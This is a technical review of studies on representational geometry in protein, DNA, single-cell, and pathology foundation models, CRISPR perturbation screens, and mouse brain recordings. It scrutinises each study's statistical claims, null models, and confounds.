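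Raju also reports that three architectures differed by a factor of only 1.3 under continuous objectives, while models of DNA with discrete tokens differed by a factor of 3,000. However, the appendix describes the networks in the first comparison as trained on binned values with cross-entropy, so they had discrete tokens too. The first factor also compares straight-line distances between successive steps, while the second compares cosine distances. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so a 3,000-fold gap in cosine distance is about a 55-fold gap in angle. The DNA models also differed in size, training data and the length of DNA they processed. The contrast between 1.3 and 3,000 therefore does not isolate the effect of discrete tokens.

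For the DNA comparison, Raju introduced 121 mutations, one at a time, into a stretch of the human gene BRCA1. One of them, C61G, causes disease, but none of the four models showed a jump in its representation at that mutation. If changing a single letter can disable a protein, a good representation should sometimes change abruptly, so the theory's standard of smoothness is questionable for DNA.

### Larger protein models react more to mutations

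Raju then audited 14 published biological models. The clearest trend came from ESM-2, a family of protein models that differ mainly in size. Raju replaced random amino acids in natural proteins and correlated the RDMs from before and after the replacement.

| Parameters | RDM correlation, 1% replaced | RDM correlation, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.966 | 0.688 |
| 35 million | 0.942 | 0.580 |
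| 150 million | 0.907 | 0.521 |
| 650 million | 0.853 | 0.443 |
| 3 billion | 0.775 | 0.299 |
| 15 billion | 0.843 | 0.344 |

The same mutations rearranged the proteins' representations more in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters. Raju interprets this as growing fragility. But larger models may also react more strongly to some replacements because they have learned more about which amino acids matter. Random replacements without measured effects can't separate the two explanations, but mutations whose effects have been measured in the laboratory could. If a model has learned which amino acids matter, harmful mutations should move a protein's representation much farther than harmless ones, whereas in a fragile model both should move it about equally far.

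Raju calls the recovery at 15 billion parameters illusory because the whole cloud of points drifts more in the largest model. When the proteins were reversed, rotating and rescaling removed 26% of the mismatch for that model and 5% for the smallest. But rotating and rescaling don't change a cosine RDM, so such a drift cannot explain the rise in RDM correlation.

These correlations are more informative than the composite score that Raju uses to rank models, which averages four measures. One measure correlates the distances within one random set of inputs with the distances within another set that shares none of those inputs. The entries in the two lists of distances don't correspond to each other, so the expected correlation is about zero. Another measure does nearly the same with a few shared reference points. A perfectly stable model would therefore have a composite score of about 0.5, and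 no model in the audit scores higher than 0.50.

### Three ways to fail

A representation can also be stable because it contains very little. To check for this, Raju estimated how much the embeddings reduce uncertainty about simple biological features, a quantity called mutual information. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to narrowing the possibilities by a factor of about 2.7. The estimates came from a neural network trained to tell true pairs of embeddings and features from mismatched ones. Raju subtracted the network's estimate for random embeddings and used the results to distinguish three patterns of failure.

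In *local–global decoupling*, a model captures short stretches but doesn't combine them into a whole. The example is Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters, whose embeddings of 8,192-letter sequences carried only 14% more information than its embeddings of 128-letter sequences. But the features in this test were the frequencies of letters and of adjacent pairs. These would not reflect most long-range biology, such as a distant stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, however well the model represented it.

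*Representational compression* means that a model concentrates useful information and warps the geometry in the process. Raju's example is OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and in this test started from the embeddings of another model, ESM-1b. OpenFold's processing raised the estimated information by between 2.3 and 2.5 nats and changed the arrangement of the proteins. That change is expected, though, because OpenFold's task is to turn sequences into structures. The estimates are also implausibly high. Identifying one of the 400 proteins in the sample takes ln 400, or 6.0 nats, yet the estimates before subtraction range from 11.0 to 14.3 nats. This suggests that the estimating network overfitted.

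A model shows *geometric vacuity* when its geometry is smooth because its embeddings contain almost no information. Raju applies this label to ProtMamba, a protein model with 108 million parameters. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes could distinguish human proteins from those of the bacterium *E. coli* using its embeddings, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Raju considers the model otherwise competent because its perplexity, roughly the number of options it has left at each step, was a "reasonable" 40.1. But guessing at random among the 20 standard amino acids would do better, with a perplexity of 20. The model's output layer also produced invalid numbers at the reduced precision Raju used to extract the embeddings. It is more likely that the model did not run properly in this setup.

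Raju concludes that no model with discrete tokens combined low distortion, high information and global coherence. But the information estimates cover only four of the 14 models and leave out Caduceus, one of the most stable.

### Reading DNA from the other strand

The best-controlled experiment in the audit concerns a symmetry of DNA. The molecule has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C always opposite G. Swapping each letter for its partner and reversing the order gives the sequence of the other strand, called the reverse complement, so AACG becomes CGTT. Both strings describe the same piece of DNA, so a model that represents the molecule itself should arrange a set of pieces in the same way whichever strand it reads.

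On real human DNA, Evo 2 seemed to do this, with a correlation of about 0.87 between the RDMs for the two strands, but on random DNA the correlation was only 0.14. To find out why, Raju compared four sets of 10,000 sequences of 1,000 letters each.

| Sequences | What they share with real DNA | RDM correlation between strands |
|---|---|---|
| Human chromosome 22 | Everything | 0.873 |
| The same sequences, shuffled | Each sequence's exact count of every adjacent pair | 0.858 |
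| Generated from average pair frequencies | The overall frequencies only | 0.167 |
| Random letters | Nothing | 0.139 |

Shuffling destroys genes, repeated elements and every other arrangement longer than two letters, but the correlation hardly fell. The high score on real DNA is therefore not evidence that Evo 2 has learned the symmetry, although an auditor who tested only real DNA would have concluded that it had.

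Raju's further claim that Evo 2 merely counts short subsequences does not follow. The reverse complement turns every AA into a TT and every AC into a GT, so it rearranges a table of counts in the same way for every sequence. A model that only listed those counts would keep all its distances unchanged and score 1 even on random DNA. A better explanation is that real sequences differ greatly in composition, such as their share of G and C, which is the same on both strands. These differences could dominate the distances in both the real and the shuffled sequences, but they nearly disappear in generated sequences, which all have close to average composition. Evo 2 may represent much more about real DNA than this measure detects.

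The experiment also shows that discrete tokens do not have to break the symmetry. Caduceus reads DNA one letter at a time, but its architecture has the symmetry built in, and its correlation between strands was at least 0.9999 on both random and real DNA. Raju also tried to train the symmetry into another model, DNABERT-2, by pulling each sequence's embedding towards that of its reverse complement. The two embeddings became identical, but the model also became almost insensitive to mutations. Raju attributes this to the tax too. A simpler explanation is that the training, as Raju describes it, did nothing to keep different sequences apart, so the model could meet the training objective by mapping all of them to nearly the same place.

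None of this links the geometry to a practical error. Raju compared Evo 2's next-letter predictions on the two strands and found agreement at 28% to 30% of positions. But the same position on the two strands corresponds to different parts of the molecule, and unrelated predictions would agree about a quarter of the time anyway, because there are only four letters. It would be more useful to check whether the model's prediction about a disease mutation depends on which strand it is given.

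### A search through 141 hypotheses

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used a language model to search for any geometric structure that might be biologically meaningful, whereas Raju's audit started from a theory about what should go wrong. One part of the automated system proposed hypotheses, and another wrote and ran the code to test them. The system tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds, using earlier results to inform each new batch.

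The main model audited was scGPT, which was trained on gene activity in single cells. Each point in the cloud is a gene, and its position is the average of the model's activations for that gene across many cells. Most of the tests checked whether geometry could distinguish pairs in which one gene regulates the other, according to published databases. The score was the AUC, which here is the chance that a regulatory pair ranks above a non-regulatory one.

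Kendiukhov compared the results with several kinds of null, each of which removes a different explanation:

- shuffling the features across genes, which destroys the geometry
- shuffling the labels that mark regulatory pairs
- rewiring the network of nearest neighbours while keeping each gene's number of neighbours
- shuffling labels only among pairs with similar coexpression, meaning that their activity rises and falls together to a similar degree

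The result often depended on the choice of null. For example, the search looked for loops, which form when we connect points within a gradually increasing distance of each other. Loops were more prominent than in feature-shuffled data in 11 of the model's 12 layers for lung data, and in all 12 for the other two datasets. None of the 24 tests against rewired networks was significant. Kendiukhov infers that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. The result suggests the opposite, because rewiring changes the neighbours, yet the loops were not significantly more prominent in the original networks than in the rewired ones. Random rewiring may also create loops of its own, which would make this null too strict.

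One of the distance measures that follow the curved shape of the cloud improved the AUC by 0.017 over straight-line distance. This improvement also shrank, to 0.008, against the null that accounts for coexpression, and was then no longer significant in two of the three datasets. Much of it evidently came from genes that are active together, which an analyst can find without a foundation model.

Large effects were not always robust. The table shows the gain in AUC over a baseline and the number of combinations of dataset and test split in which the gain still exceeded the 95th percentile of the null distribution.

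| Geometric property | Gain in AUC | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and repression match clusters of genes | +0.094 | All |
| Several geometric features together | +0.074 | 6 of 6 |
| Local curvature around gene pairs | +0.026 | 6 of 6 |
| Curvature of bridges between clusters | +0.079 | 0 of 6 |
| Rules based on biological annotations | +0.112 | 1 of 6 |

The first row shows the study's strongest result, which combines clusters of genes in the model with a database that records whether one gene activates or represses another. Part of the predictive power therefore comes from the database rather than the geometry. When the system added further annotations, the gain rose to as much as 0.134, but the number of combinations that passed fell to zero out of nine.

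Overall, about 70 hypotheses clearly failed and 30 were inconclusive. Of the 40 or so that had results in the predicted direction, about 27 passed the test against their main null and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test.

### What the strict null corrects, and what it doesn't

A search this large will produce some positive results by luck. If all 141 hypotheses were false, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass, and the chance of none passing would be less than one in a thousand. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 0.05 to about 0.00035.

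The strict test instead requires the real result for each hypothesis to exceed the 95th percentile of the results under each kind of null. This prevents an investigator from choosing a lenient comparison, but it does not correct for the number of hypotheses, since each false one could still pass up to one time in twenty.

If seven hypotheses passed by chance, they would make up about half of those that passed. The real number is probably lower, because Kendiukhov called a finding robust only if it held in all three datasets and for two ways of separating training genes from test genes. But these checks reuse the same model and databases, so they aren't independent. The system also chose new hypotheses using the results of earlier ones on the same data, and a correction based only on the count of 141 doesn't account for that.

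Another limit is that the feature shuffle used only 20 to 24 repetitions, so its 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the highest one or two values. Counting how many of 20 shuffles exceed the real result can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. The smaller p-values that Kendiukhov reports for the loops must therefore come from pooling results or from assuming a shape for the null distribution.

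In the final strict audit, the average margin over the highest null was +0.012 in immune tissue, −0.008 in lung tissue and −0.023 in a second set of lung data. Several earlier results had also held only in immune tissue. Kendiukhov suggests that the genes that control immune cells may fall into unusually distinct groups, or that the databases may cover them better. Repeating the tests with immune and lung genes matched for how thoroughly biologists have studied them would help decide between these explanations. Testing on a tissue and a database that the system had not used during the search would be a better guard against luck.

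Kendiukhov did not test whether the surviving structure helps with a practical task. Kendiukhov's earlier work gives some reason to doubt that it does. Attention patterns in scGPT and Geneformer, another single-cell model, reflected known gene relationships but did not improve on trivial baselines for predicting what happens when researchers alter a gene.

### Do independent models agree on the arrangement of genes?

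Kendiukhov regards agreement between scGPT and Geneformer as the best evidence that the geometry is biological. After canonical correlation analysis aligned the two models' embeddings, the distances between genes in one model correlated at 0.75 with those in the other. For 72% of genes, the nearest point in the other model was the same gene. The experiments typically used about 320 genes, so about 0.3% would match by chance. The p-value of 0.00003 would remain significant even after Bonferroni correction.

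Yet 19 other methods for matching genes between the two models each found the right partner less than 1% of the time. Kendiukhov concludes that the models share an overall shape but not the position of each gene, and that translation between them is impossible at the level of genes. This seems to conflict with the 72%. Canonical correlation analysis requires known gene pairs to align the models, whereas many of the matching methods must infer the pairs from the shape alone. That may explain most of the gap, though some of the 19 methods also started from a few known pairs. If so, translation is possible using the gene names, which both models provide.

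Agreement does not have to come from biology either. Both models processed cells from the same tissues, and any measurement artefact in those data could push them towards the same arrangement. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* compared 49 models of molecules, materials and proteins and found strong alignment among the protein models. Training data shaped the embeddings more than architecture did. Agreement between models trained on similar data may therefore reflect the biases in the data as well as the biology.

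### Slides that cluster by hospital

Pathology models provide a clear example of such a bias. They turn small patches of a microscope slide into embeddings, which a classifier can use to identify a cancer. But hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and these differences also end up in the embeddings.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared the influence of cancer type and medical centre in ten models by checking how often each patch's nearest neighbours shared its cancer type or its centre. Among the closest 200 neighbours, the centre had more influence than the cancer type in every model except Virchow2. Virchow2 was also the only model to score above 1 on a robustness index based on the closest 50 neighbours, where a value above 1 means that cancer type dominates.

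The finding is easy to interpret because the audit compares a specific unwanted influence directly with the wanted one. Anyone repeating the audit on other slides should first check how often neighbours would match by chance. With four hospitals and 20 cancer types in equal numbers, a random neighbour would share the hospital 25% of the time but the cancer type only 5%.

This geometry can cause errors when hospitals treat different mixes of cancers. If most of the lung cancers in the training data come from one hospital, a classifier can do well by recognising that hospital's stain, but then mistake the hospital's breast cancers for lung cancers. If every hospital contributes the same mix of cancers, the stain doesn't help predict the cancer type, and a linear classifier may learn to ignore it. A search tool that retrieves the most similar slides has no such training step, so it would return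 slides from the same hospital in either case. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* also examines how differences between centres affect predictions from the embeddings, which neither Raju's audit nor Kendiukhov's search does.

### When a silhouette score hides a batch effect

Single-cell researchers face the same problem when they merge data from several laboratories. They want cells of the same type to mix regardless of where they came from, and often check this with the silhouette score. For each cell, the score is

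s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to cells in its own group and b is the average distance to cells in the nearest other group. If the groups are laboratories, a score near zero should mean that the cells have mixed well.

The score can miss a gap between laboratories because it compares each cell's own laboratory only with the nearest other one. Suppose that four laboratories measure the same type of cell. After the data are merged, the cells from laboratories 1 and 2 overlap completely, as do those from laboratories 3 and 4, but a wide gap separates the two pairs. A cell from laboratory 1 might have an average distance of 1 to cells from its own laboratory, 1 to those from laboratory 2, and 10 to those from laboratories 3 and 4. Its score is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, which indicates perfect mixing. Every other cell also scores 0, because the calculation leaves out the distance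 of 10.

An analyst who trusted this score could choose a poor method for merging the data and then report the two clouds as two cell subtypes. The neighbour counts from the pathology audit would show the mistake, because no cell from laboratory 1 would have a close neighbour from laboratories 3 or 4.

Silhouette scores based on cell types favour compact, well-separated groups, but cells maturing from one type into another form a continuous path. A method that preserves this path can score lower than one that breaks it into clumps, even though biologists studying development need to see the path.

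## Does the geometry of cell responses say more than the size of the effect?

Cells also form a cloud of points once researchers have measured the activity of thousands of genes in each one. In a single-cell CRISPR screen, also called Perturb-seq, researchers add a mixture of guides to a large population of cells. A guide is a short piece of RNA that directs a CRISPR protein to cut, silence or activate one gene. The researchers later sequence the RNA in each cell to learn which guide it received and how active its genes were.

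Researchers usually summarize a perturbation by how far the average perturbed cell has moved from the average untreated cell. But if silencing a gene makes half the cells mature and the other half die, the average describes neither group. In *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*, Raju (2026) asked whether cells with the same perturbation move in the same direction, and how much knowing this adds to knowing the size of the effect. Raju concludes that it adds very little, although two of his earlier texts had presented directional agreement as a new way to study gene regulation.

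### How distance and direction are tied together

The analysis first reduces each cell's gene activity to 50 coordinates. The shift of cell i, written dᵢ, is its position minus the average position of the untreated control cells. The average shift over all n cells with the same perturbation is d̄, and its length is the effect magnitude:

M = ‖d̄‖

Directional coherence is the average cosine similarity between each cell's shift and the average shift:

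S = (1/n) × Σᵢ (dᵢ · d̄) / (‖dᵢ‖ × ‖d̄‖)

A coherence of 1 means all the cells moved in exactly the same direction, and a value near 0 means their directions were scattered. Raju also calls this score Shesha, but it is calculated without splitting the features.

Suppose each cell's shift consists of a common part of length m and scatter of length 3 at right angles to it, and the scatter cancels out in the average. The magnitude is then m. Each shift has length √(m² + 9), so the coherence is m/√(m² + 9), which is 0.32 for m = 1, 0.71 for m = 3 and 0.95 for m = 9. The coherence rises because the common part gets longer while the scatter stays the same.

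Even without these assumptions, the magnitude M equals the average, over all cells, of the length of the shift times its cosine with d̄. If all the shifts have the same length L, the coherence equals M/L.

Raju argues that the relationship is still not a tautology. Geometrically, cells could move a short distance in nearly the same direction, or a long distance in scattered directions. But a short, coherent shift is hard to produce in practice. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure where it was before the perturbation. Researchers instead measure its shift from the average control cell, so the shift includes all the variation that already existed among the cells.

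For example, suppose that untreated cells lie at a distance of 3 from their average, and that a perturbation moves every cell by the same vector of length 1, at right angles to the variation among them. The coherence is only 0.32, even though every cell responds identically. To reach 0.95, the perturbation would also have to reduce the cells' distance from their average to about 0.33. If most perturbations leave the variation among cells roughly unchanged, coherence and magnitude should rise together.

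### The case for a new axis

The January 2026 version of the paper on geometric stability analysed four screens. Rank correlations between coherence and magnitude ranged from 0.746 to 0.963, and Raju interpreted high coherence as a sign of coordinated gene regulation. The main text reports 811 perturbations, but the appendix lists only 422. The appendix also gives a correlation of 0.985 for one screen, which is above that range.

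The appendix also contains a simulation that should have prompted caution. Raju generated artificial cells from a common shift plus random noise, with no gene regulation. The ratio of shift to noise had a correlation of 0.999 with coherence. Magnitude alone had a correlation of only 0.64, but the simulation mixed four noise levels. At any single noise level, magnitude and coherence would have ranked the perturbations almost identically.

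Coherence also tends to be lower when there are more cells. The appendix reports a correlation of −0.65 across the four screens, although the main text describes coherence as effectively independent of cell number. Small groups get inflated scores because each cell is compared with an average that includes it. If n cells move in unrelated directions, their coherence is about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten cells, the minimum in the January paper, and 0.10 for 100. The later paper requires at least 50 cells per perturbation and uses at most 100, which removes most of this bias.

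*From Syntax to Semantics* (Raju, March 2026) called geometric stability a missing axis of perturbation biology. The essay proposed judging edited cells by their coherence as well as by the efficiency and specificity of the edit. It suggested that coherence could identify screening results likely to replicate and flag cell therapies at risk of drifting into an unwanted state.

In the essay, Raju acknowledged that coherence correlated strongly with magnitude but argued that the exceptions were informative. The main example compares the genes CEBPA and KLF1. CEBPA influences many processes, and combinations that included it had large effects but lower coherence than a straight line through the data predicted. KLF1, which controls the maturation of red blood cells, had moderate effects and high coherence. Raju took this as evidence that coherence distinguishes broad regulators from specialised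 ones.

Fitting a straight line could produce this contrast by itself. Coherence cannot exceed 1, so it levels off as magnitude grows. A line fitted to the three cases above, with magnitudes of 1, 3 and 9, predicts a coherence of 0.56 for the middle one and 0.98 for the largest, but the true values are 0.71 and 0.95. The middle perturbation therefore looks unusually coherent and the largest unusually scattered, even though the scatter is the same in both.

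The later paper includes a related test on the same screen. Gene pairs that included a red-blood-cell gene had a higher median coherence than other pairs (0.568 versus 0.465), but the difference disappeared once Raju accounted for magnitude.

### Six screens and 2,285 perturbations

The later paper dates from April 2026, and the figures here come from its late August version. It covers six datasets, each named after the first author of the paper that published it. The last two columns show how much of the variance in coherence ranks each measure of effect size leaves unexplained.

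| Screen | Effect on genes | Perturbations | Correlation of coherence with magnitude | Unexplained by magnitude | Unexplained by energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | Activated | 236 | 0.950 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Adamson, main | Silenced | 87 | 0.951 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Adamson, pilot | Silenced | 8 | 0.976 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Dixit | Cut | 98 | 0.843 | 28.9% | 10.8% |
| Papalexi | Cut | 24 | 0.945 | 10.7% | 8.8% |
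| Replogle | Silenced | 1,832 | 0.977 | 4.6% | 3.9% |

Energy distance is twice the average distance between a perturbed cell and a control cell, minus both the average distance between two perturbed cells and the average distance between two control cells. Raju's main result, that effect size accounts for 89% to 96% of the variance in coherence, uses energy distance to measure effect size. Ordinary magnitude accounts for only 71% of the variance in the Dixit screen. Energy distance accounts for more because, like coherence, it depends on how widely the perturbed cells scatter.

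Dixit is also the exception we would expect from the algebra. In the January analysis of that screen, coherence correlated at −0.84 with the spread of cells around their own average. This spread evidently differed between perturbations, so magnitude alone could not determine coherence.

Raju checked whether the link depended on the coordinates by recalculating both quantities from the embeddings of scGPT, a single-cell foundation model. The correlations were still between 0.851 and 0.935. This is weak evidence of a biological link, because the algebra is the same in any coordinates.

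The ranking of perturbations by coherence was much less robust to the choice of coordinates. The correlation between rankings from the original coordinates and from scGPT ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. With PHATE, a method for visualizing developmental paths, the correlation in the Replogle screen was 0.44, compared with 0.68 for magnitude. A perturbation that looks coherent in one set of coordinates may therefore look scattered in another.

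Another check used TRADE, a method by Nadig and colleagues (2025) that estimates the overall impact of a perturbation from the change in each gene's activity, without using the cells' positions. In the Replogle screen, this impact correlated at 0.912 with coherence and 0.919 with magnitude. Raju considers this the cleanest evidence that the link between coherence and magnitude does not come only from how they are defined. However, any measure that closely tracks magnitude would correlate with TRADE's estimate about as well as magnitude does, whether it tracks magnitude because of biology or because of its formula.

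Guides that fail in some cells could also create the link between coherence and magnitude. Non-responding cells lower the average shift, and their own shifts point in arbitrary directions, so they reduce both measures. To test this, Raju kept only the cells that a score by Song and colleagues (2025) classified as responders, typically 36% to 58% of the cells with a given guide. The correlation changed by no more than 0.05 in any screen. Failed guides therefore don't explain the link, at least if the classification is right.

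### Correlations that disappear when effect size is held constant

Because coherence is so close to magnitude, it will correlate with almost anything related to the size of the effect. A partial correlation removes this influence. For coherence S, magnitude M and some third quantity Y, it is

(r_SY − r_SM × r_MY) / √((1 − r_SM²) × (1 − r_MY²))

where each r is the rank correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. The numerator is the observed correlation minus the one that magnitude alone would produce.

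The Norman screen includes 105 perturbations of single genes and 131 of two genes at once. The combinations are more coherent (the correlation between combination and coherence is 0.424), and the January paper noted a similar pattern in the Dixit screen. But the combinations also have larger effects. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.46 between combination and magnitude, so magnitude alone would produce a correlation of 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.44 between combination and coherence, slightly more than the observed 0.424.

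| Quantity compared with coherence | Screen | Correlation | After accounting for magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genes rather than one | Norman | +0.424 | −0.048 |
| Agreement between guides for the same gene | Replogle | +0.332 | +0.006 |
| Activity of apoptosis genes | Replogle | +0.187 | −0.294 |
| Activity of p53 genes | Replogle | +0.239 | −0.400 |
| Activity of DDIT3 | Replogle | +0.350 | −0.250 |

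The second row tests the March proposal that coherence could identify results likely to replicate. If it could, two guides for the same gene should shift cells in more similar directions when the gene's coherence is high. They do, but only because genes with large effects have both higher coherence and better agreement between guides. After accounting for magnitude, the correlation between coherence and guide agreement is 0.006 in the Replogle screen and 0.183 in the Papalexi screen.

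Neither value can be distinguished from zero. The Replogle result covers 104 genes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.23, so it makes a strong relationship unlikely. The Papalexi result covers only 23 genes, and its interval runs from −0.32 to 0.64, so it rules out very little.

Raju also warns against the substitute of splitting the cells with one guide into random halves and checking whether the halves agree. If the cells' shifts are well aligned, the halves will agree almost automatically, so their agreement doesn't show that another experiment would give the same result.

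### The link with apoptosis and p53

The correlations between coherence and stress-related genes change sign when magnitude is held constant. Apoptosis is programmed cell death. p53 is a protein that responds to DNA damage and other stress, and DDIT3 is a gene that stressed cells activate. The March essay reported a correlation of −0.28 between coherence and DDIT3 activity among essential genes in the Replogle screen. Across the whole screen, the correlation is positive before adjusting for magnitude.

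The correlation for apoptosis reverses because a small difference is divided by a small number. The activity of apoptosis genes has a correlation of 0.254 with magnitude, so magnitude alone would produce a correlation of 0.977 × 0.254 = 0.248 with coherence. The observed correlation is 0.187, which is 0.061 lower. Dividing this difference by about 0.21 gives a partial correlation of about −0.3. Perturbations that activate apoptosis genes are thus slightly less coherent than others with effects of the same size.

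This could be biological, if stressed cells fail in different ways, or technical, if dying cells yield poorer measurements and so appear more scattered. Raju therefore also controlled for three indicators of cell quality: the share of mitochondrial RNA, the number of genes detected and the total number of RNA molecules counted. When these are held constant along with magnitude and energy distance, the partial correlation for apoptosis is −0.33 in the Norman screen and −0.29 in Replogle. For p53 it is −0.38 in Replogle.

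Both links are also negative in the three smaller screens that Raju could score, but none of those results passed every test. Even in the large screens, the links are small and account for less than 1% of the total variance in coherence. Adjusting for the quality indicators doesn't identify the cause either, because apoptosis changes those indicators, so the adjustment may remove some of the biological effect along with the measurement problems.

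The links disappear when TRADE's impact measure replaces magnitude as the control, with partial correlations of +0.005 for both apoptosis and p53 in the Replogle screen. Raju concludes that the links depend on how one defines effect size. But TRADE's measure leaves about 17% of the variance in coherence unexplained, compared with 5% for magnitude, and much of the extra variance comes from magnitude. Magnitude's positive relationship with apoptosis can then cancel the negative link.

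Holding both measures constant avoids this problem. The published correlations imply that the result would then be about −0.29 for apoptosis and −0.39 for p53, almost the same as when only magnitude is held constant. The statistical pattern in the Replogle screen is therefore firmer than the test with TRADE suggests, but it is still tiny and unexplained.

Raju suggests an experiment that might reveal the cause. Researchers can partly control the size of the effect by weakening a guide with mismatches to its target gene. They could then try to vary coherence while holding the size of the effect constant, and see whether apoptosis follows.

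### Measuring uneven responses more directly

Among perturbations of equal magnitude, coherence carries some information about how unevenly cells respond, but it cannot show what kind of unevenness it is. Suppose again that cells have a natural scatter of 3. In one population, 71% of the cells shift by 4.24 in the same direction and the rest don't respond. In another, every cell shifts by 4.24, but half go in one direction and half at right angles to it. Both populations have a magnitude of 3 and a coherence of 0.58, whereas a uniform response of the same magnitude would have a coherence of 0.71.

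A laboratory would want to treat these cases differently, because a better guide might fix the first population, while the second might contain two cell types that need separate study. Raju built a simulator to test whether coherence could distinguish such cases, but could not calibrate the simulator. With the same settings, it produced a coherence of 0.593 or 0.144, depending on which real perturbation served as the reference.

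Other researchers have assessed each cell separately. Song and colleagues' score estimates how strongly a cell responded to its guide. Mixscape (Papalexi and colleagues, 2021) sorts cells into responders and non-responders. Raju compared the two on 23,290 cells from the Norman screen and found that they agreed on only 68%. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, given how many cells each method classified as responders.

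Estimates of the share of cells that fail to respond also differ widely. Raju cites a range of roughly 0% to 25% from Garbulowski and colleagues (2024) for K562 cells, the leukaemia cell line used in most of these screens. Raju's own analysis, using Song and colleagues' score, found a typical share of 42% to 64%.

Raju recommends reporting how any new measure of uneven responses correlates with effect size, and testing the new measure against at least one effect-size measure built in a different way. The correlation takes almost no effort to compute, but Raju found no published report of it for any measure of this kind.

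## What does geometry show about brains, and about networks as models of brains?

Neuroscientists can record the same neurons many times while an animal looks at the same picture, whereas cell biologists can sequence a cell only once because sequencing destroys it. Neuroscientists can therefore check whether the geometry of a brain area's responses is the same on different trials, and whether it changes over minutes or weeks. They can also compare it with the geometry of an artificial network that receives the same pictures. Recordings show that the geometry changes even within one session. A network can predict a good deal of a brain area's activity, but this is weaker evidence that the two work in the same way than it appears to be.

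### How repeatable is the geometry of a brain area?

The January 2026 version of Raju's paper on geometric stability analysed recordings that Steinmetz and colleagues published in 2019. Mice saw patterns of varying contrast on their left and right. They turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast pattern to the centre, or held still if no pattern appeared, and received water for correct responses. Raju used 26 sessions covering 68 brain areas, which gave 229 area-sessions (one area recorded in one session). The main test of behaviour included 228 of them.

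For each area-session, Raju split the trials into odd and even, averaged the neurons' responses to each of nine contrast combinations, and built an RDM from each half. The score is the rank correlation between the two RDMs. The last column of the table gives a different measure, the cosine similarity between the average response early and late in the session.

| Region | Area-sessions | Agreement between trial halves | Early–late similarity |
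|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | 6 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Motor cortex | 10 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Visual cortex | 29 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Thalamus | 21 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Midbrain | 15 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Other areas | 90 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Frontal cortex | 18 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Hippocampus | 39 | 0.19 | 0.94 |

Raju interpreted the third column as a hierarchy and suggested that the striatum is at the top because it consistently encodes links between actions and rewards. But the striatum's score comes from only six area-sessions, and the confidence intervals of the top five regions overlap. The hippocampus does score clearly lower than most of them, but this may not reflect a general property of the hippocampus. If an area barely responds to contrast, the distances between its nine average responses are mostly noise, so the two halves will not match.

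Raju also measured, for each area-session, how strongly the size of the population's response on a trial correlated with whether the mouse responded correctly. This neural–behavioural coupling was higher where stability (the agreement between trial halves) was higher, but the correlation was only 0.18, or about 3% of the variance in ranks. Stability had no significant relationship with the mice's average accuracy or with the change in accuracy during a session. The result for change in accuracy is based on 26 sessions, and its confidence interval of −0.47 to 0.34 does not rule out a moderate relationship.

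Raju suggested that changes in the neural responses within a session may not affect behaviour. However, the mice's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on average between the first and second halves of a session. These recordings therefore don't show neural responses changing while behaviour stays constant.

### Splitting trials or splitting neurons

The mouse analysis split the trials, but feature-split stability requires splitting each area's neurons. The resulting score, which the paper also called Shesha, is the usual split-half reliability of an RDM.

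Splitting the trials in half and splitting the neurons in half can give opposite results. Suppose one neuron responds only to contrast on the left, another responds only to contrast on the right, and each responds the same way every time a stimulus is repeated. The trial halves then agree perfectly, but the two neurons arrange the stimuli differently. If a mouse instead becomes drowsy for a few trials and all its neurons respond abnormally, the neuron halves may still agree because they share the disturbance, while the trial halves do not.

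*Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026) does split the neurons, and it compares the distances between locations that the animal visited, so its scores are not evidence for or against the table's low value for the hippocampus.

The revised version of Raju's paper drops the trial split and the claims of a regional hierarchy and a link with behaviour. It uses the mouse recordings only to test whether feature-split stability tracks CKA similarity, and finds a correlation of 0.01 across 846 configurations. The configurations are not independent observations, because they are all recordings from the same 26 sessions, altered in ways such as adding noise or removing neurons.

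### What survived a stricter analysis

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, repeated the trial split on all 39 sessions, from ten mice. This time each area-session contributed ten neurons at a time and two repetitions of each stimulus per half, so that areas with more data had no advantage. Agreement averaged only 0.04 across 312 area-sessions. Such small samples make the RDMs very noisy, so this figure is not comparable with the January scores.

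The regions differed in the same direction as before, with 0.076 for visual areas, 0.067 for motor areas and 0.019 for hippocampal areas. None of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only ten mice, the test had little chance of finding a significant difference. It compares the average difference between two regions with the averages obtained by reversing the sign for some of the mice. Ten mice allow 1,024 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. The correction multiplied the p-value for visual versus hippocampal areas, 0.004, by 46, which would have raised even the smallest possible p-value to 0.09. The new analysis therefore no longer supports a hierarchy, but it does not show that the regions are equally reliable.

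The link with behaviour also disappeared, with an association of −0.01. Raju now measured reliability and coupling on separate sets of trials, so that shared noise could not produce a correlation between them. The test differed from January's in that coupling now meant the relationship between response size and the direction the mouse turned the wheel, rather than whether the mouse was correct. Reliability also didn't significantly predict how well a decoder could identify the stimulus or the mouse's choice.

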